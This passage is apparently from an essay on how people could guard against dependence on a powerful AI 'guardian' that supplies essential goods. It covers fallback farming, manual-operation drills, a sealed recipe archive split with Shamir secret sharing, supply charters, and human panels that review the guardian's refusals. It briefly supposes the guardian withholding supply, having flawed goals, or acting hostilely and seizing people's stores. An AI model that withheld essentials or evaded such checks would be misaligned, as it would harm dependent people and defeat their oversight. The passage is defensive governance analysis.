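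Foods that need more advanced technology are a poor basis for the minimum. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that feeding one person on microbes grown from natural gas takes electricity equal to about 6 per cent of America's production per head, and small groups of survivors would struggle to make or maintain the equipment. Ordinary farms, seeds and draft animals are a better basis because villagers can keep them going.

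Electricity needs simple backups too. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which places would cope best with a global catastrophe. It notes that Ukraine was able to return its grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks, but that more modern grids are less likely to have this option. ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after disasters, describes a study of cars modified to generate electricity from wood gas, which could power critical services locally.

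For medicine, the oldest adequate method may be the best choice. Until the 1980s, manufacturers extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. The modern method uses genetically engineered bacteria, so teaching it would spread skills much closer to those a guardian might want to restrict. Pig insulin is a little less convenient for patients, but it would keep most of them alive.

The minimum would be expensive. Suppose it leaves people 3 points worse off each year and raises F from 20 to 45. If the guardian has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a failure lasting fifty years, the average loss falls by 0.001 × 50 × 25, or 1.25 points a year, which is less than the 3 points given up. People might still want the minimum, because averaging gives a slightly poorer life for everyone the same weight as mass death for a few generations. The case is stronger if whoever directs the guardian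 bargains for a share of its benefits. With an equal split, raising F by 25 would leave people 12.5 points better off every year.

### Practising without the provider

Equipment is of little use if nobody can operate it, and airlines already have this problem with autopilots. *Flightpath Management* (2022), advice from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and that accident data show their manual skills fading. American federal regulations (eCFR, *Pilots*) therefore require airline pilots to have completed certain simulator exercises within the previous 24 months, including flying slowly by hand, coping with unreliable speed readings and recovering from a dangerous angle.

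The FAA recommends adding unexpected tasks to familiar exercises, because pilots know the familiar ones so well that a good result may not show how they would handle anything else. It also encourages, but does not require, airlines to let pilots fly by hand on real flights when conditions are suitable.

Under a guardian, a town could run its hospital and waterworks without the supply for two weeks a year. If F was 60 and V was 100, the exercise would lower the year's average by about 1.5 points. It would also show people the actual value of F. But a short exercise may test only the stocks. A waterworks with thirty days' worth of chlorine would pass a two-week test even if nobody in the country could make chlorine.

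A few regions would therefore have to manage alone for much longer. If one region in a hundred did so for a year at a time, the average loss across everyone would be only 0.4 points, but the people of that region would bear all of it. Patients who needed a drug that only the guardian could make would have to be exempt, so the exercise would leave out the people whom a real failure would hurt most.

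### An archive that opens only after a failure

None of these safeguards would let people make the guardian's products themselves, because they would still lack its knowledge. Software escrow is a way to promise knowledge without handing it over immediately. A developer gives a neutral agent the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to repair or change a program. If the developer goes bankrupt or abandons the product, the agent releases the code to the customer. A guardian could deposit the instructions for making its products in a sealed archive on similar terms.

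Escrow deposits can be incomplete or out of date, so some customers pay the agent to check that the code produces a working program. A secret recipe is harder to check because somebody has to be allowed to read it. People could open a random sample of the harmless recipes and try to follow them. If 10 per cent were faulty, a sample of 22 would reveal at least one fault about nine times in ten. The results would be weak evidence about the dangerous recipes, which would have to stay closed. Even accurate recipes may leave out something important, as the makers of Fogbank found, and only trained scientists could use them.

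It would also be unwise to give the whole archive to one agent, who might sell it or lose it. People could instead encrypt the archive and divide the key among nine keyholders, so that any five could open it and any four could not. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to do this with secret sharing, the method that could also split an AI's weights between countries. A straight line is enough if any two shares should reveal the secret. For five, a computer treats the key as a number, s, chooses four other numbers at random and forms the curve

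q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴.

The first keyholder gets the value of q(1), the second gets q(2), and so on up to q(9). Any five of these points reveal the key, while four leave every possible key open. (In practice, the computer works with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every key equally likely.)

Ordinary padlocks could do the same job, but less conveniently. *How to Share a Secret* gives the example of eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Nine keyholders with a threshold of five would need 126 locks and 70 keys each, whereas under Shamir's method each would hold one number.

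Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10 per cent chance of being bribed, robbed or deceived over a century. An archive that one keyholder can open would then have a 10 per cent chance of being opened wrongly, but requiring any five of nine keyholders would cut that to about 0.09 per cent. The archive must also open when people need it. If a disaster left each keyholder with a 20 per cent chance of being dead or unreachable, there would be a 2 per cent chance that fewer than five remained. At 50 per cent, the archive would be as likely to stay shut as to open.

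The encryption is less secure than the divided key. No computer, however powerful, can work out the key from four shares, but a future one might break the cipher that protects the archive. The keyholders could avoid this by using Shamir's method to divide the archive itself instead of only the key, although each share would then be as large as the whole archive. They could also put medicine, energy and materials in separate archives, so that a shortage of drugs would not force them to reveal how to build a new kind of reactor.

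### Who decides that the provider has failed?

Once five keyholders have opened the archive, nobody can make the knowledge secret again. Anyone who wanted a weapon would therefore have a reason to fake a failure. They could forge reports of missing deliveries or sabotage a factory, then argue that people were dying for lack of the recipes.

One possible rule would allow the archive to open if the guardian stopped sending a regular signal. This would be easy to check, but the signal would not reliably show whether the factories were working. An attacker could block it while they were working, or the guardian could keep sending it after they had stopped.

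It would be better to base the release on whether deliveries arrive. The nine keyholders could live in different parts of the world, and each could release a share only if essential goods had failed to reach their own region for ninety days. A plotter would then have to stop deliveries to at least five regions for three months while the guardian was still working and could detect the disruption. Stockpiles would make the rule safer, since people with two years of supplies could wait much longer than ninety days to see whether deliveries resumed.

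A real failure might prevent the keyholders from reaching one another. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery plans may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. Similarly, Jehn and colleagues note that engineers can't restart electricity grids without long-distance communication, and suggest shortwave radio networks as a backup. The keyholders would need radios they could repair and a meeting place they could reach without the guardian's vehicles.

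Deliberate refusals are harder to deal with than breakdowns. If the guardian withdraws a drug because its chemistry has become dangerous, opening the archive would release that chemistry. Letting keyholders open the archive after a refusal would also let them overrule the guardian on the questions people created it to decide. Forbidding this is probably safer, but the archive would then give no protection against refusals, so other safeguards would have to.

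### What could people ask the guardian to promise?

A supply charter could set out which goods the guardian must deliver to everyone, who may order it to stop and how much notice it must give. The notice should cover the time people need to rebuild, minus the time their stocks would last. If rebuilding takes fifteen years and stocks last two, the guardian should give thirteen years' notice. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, which was reasonable for a customer with other suppliers.

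A guardian that learned how to turn a household device into a bomb could not wait thirteen years. The charter would need an exception for urgent dangers, and anybody who wanted to cut off a rival would claim there was an urgent danger. Some of this abuse would be harder if the guardian had to provide a safe substitute whenever it used the exception. For example, people might lose a convenient source of heat, but they would still have a way to keep warm.

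The charter could also require the guardian to get a human panel's approval for its refusals. The panel could judge whether a danger was real only if its members knew the secret science, which would make them targets for spies and blackmailers. Without that knowledge, they could still examine whom a refusal would harm, whether the guardian had offered a substitute, and whether one nationality was losing goods that others kept. It would be risky to let them force the guardian to release something new, but less risky to let them delay the withdrawal of a product that people had used safely for years.

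Banks in the European Union already have to plan for losing a supplier. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank must have an exit plan for every outside computer service that supports one of its critical functions. It must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data to another provider or do the work itself, and test the plan. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace. The contract must include a transition period in which the provider keeps working while the bank leaves.

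Most of these duties fall on the customer, so people could adopt them without the guardian's agreement. A hospital could be required to show each year how it would treat patients if deliveries stopped, and inspectors could check that its staff had tried the plan. The plan would often involve worse treatment, since the hospital would have no equivalent provider to switch to. But it would at least reveal which drugs had no substitute while people still had time to look for one.

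The law has less power over the providers themselves. If a major provider refuses to give information or allow an inspection, European supervisors can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The fines can total about half a per cent of a year's turnover, and even this modest threat works only because courts can collect the money.

### Can anyone hold the guardian to its word?

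No court could fine the guardian, so a charter would be only as reliable as the guardian's reasons for following it. Designers could make promise-keeping one of the guardian's basic goals. If they succeeded, the charter would protect people against many unforeseen mistakes and temptations. But a flaw in the guardian's goals might also affect how it interpreted the charter.

Reputation also gives an ordinary company a reason to keep its promises, since customers who feel cheated may not come back. A self-sufficient guardian would lose no income if people distrusted it. An aligned guardian would care about their trust for other reasons, but it would probably treat them well even without a charter.

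The people who direct the guardian could be a greater threat to the charter than the guardian itself. They might rewrite the charter in a crisis to favour their own country. One defence is to delay every change by, say, ten years, so that leaders can't benefit from rules they have just written. The United States Constitution has a milder version of this delay for congressional pay, where changes take effect only after the next election.

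People can rely less on the guardian's promises by collecting what they need in advance. Stored spare parts and a working farm would still help if the guardian broke down, but a charter would be useless because a broken guardian can't keep its promises. None of these safeguards would help much against a hostile guardian, which could seize the parts and the farm as easily as it could break the charter.

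The table gives rough judgements of each safeguard, on the assumption that the guardian isn't trying to harm people.

| Safeguard | Provider fails | People lose bargaining power | Supply is withheld | Arrangement can't be undone | Cost | Knowledge exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Strong if they outlast rebuilding, otherwise a delay | Some help | Strong against short cut-offs | Little help | Moderate: storage and regular replacement | Almost none |
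| Durable, repairable goods | Some help | Some help | Some help, unless a remote switch stops them | Little help | Low to moderate | A little, to anyone who opens them |
| Protected minimum | Strong | Strong | Strong for essentials | Some help | High, every year | Mostly old and public |
| Practice without the provider | Strong if the equipment exists | Some help | Some help | Some help | Moderate, but severe for regions that do it for long | Nothing new |
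| Sealed archive, five of nine keys | Some help, if trained people remain | Little help | None, if refusals don't count as failure | Little help | Low for the archive, high for keeping scientists trained | None until it opens, then possibly everything in it |
| Supply charter with notice | None after a sudden breakdown | Some help while the guardian follows it | Some help | Little help | Low | None |
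| Human approval of refusals | None | Little help | Some help | Little help | Moderate | None, or some to the panel |
| Tested exit plans | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help | Moderate | Almost none |
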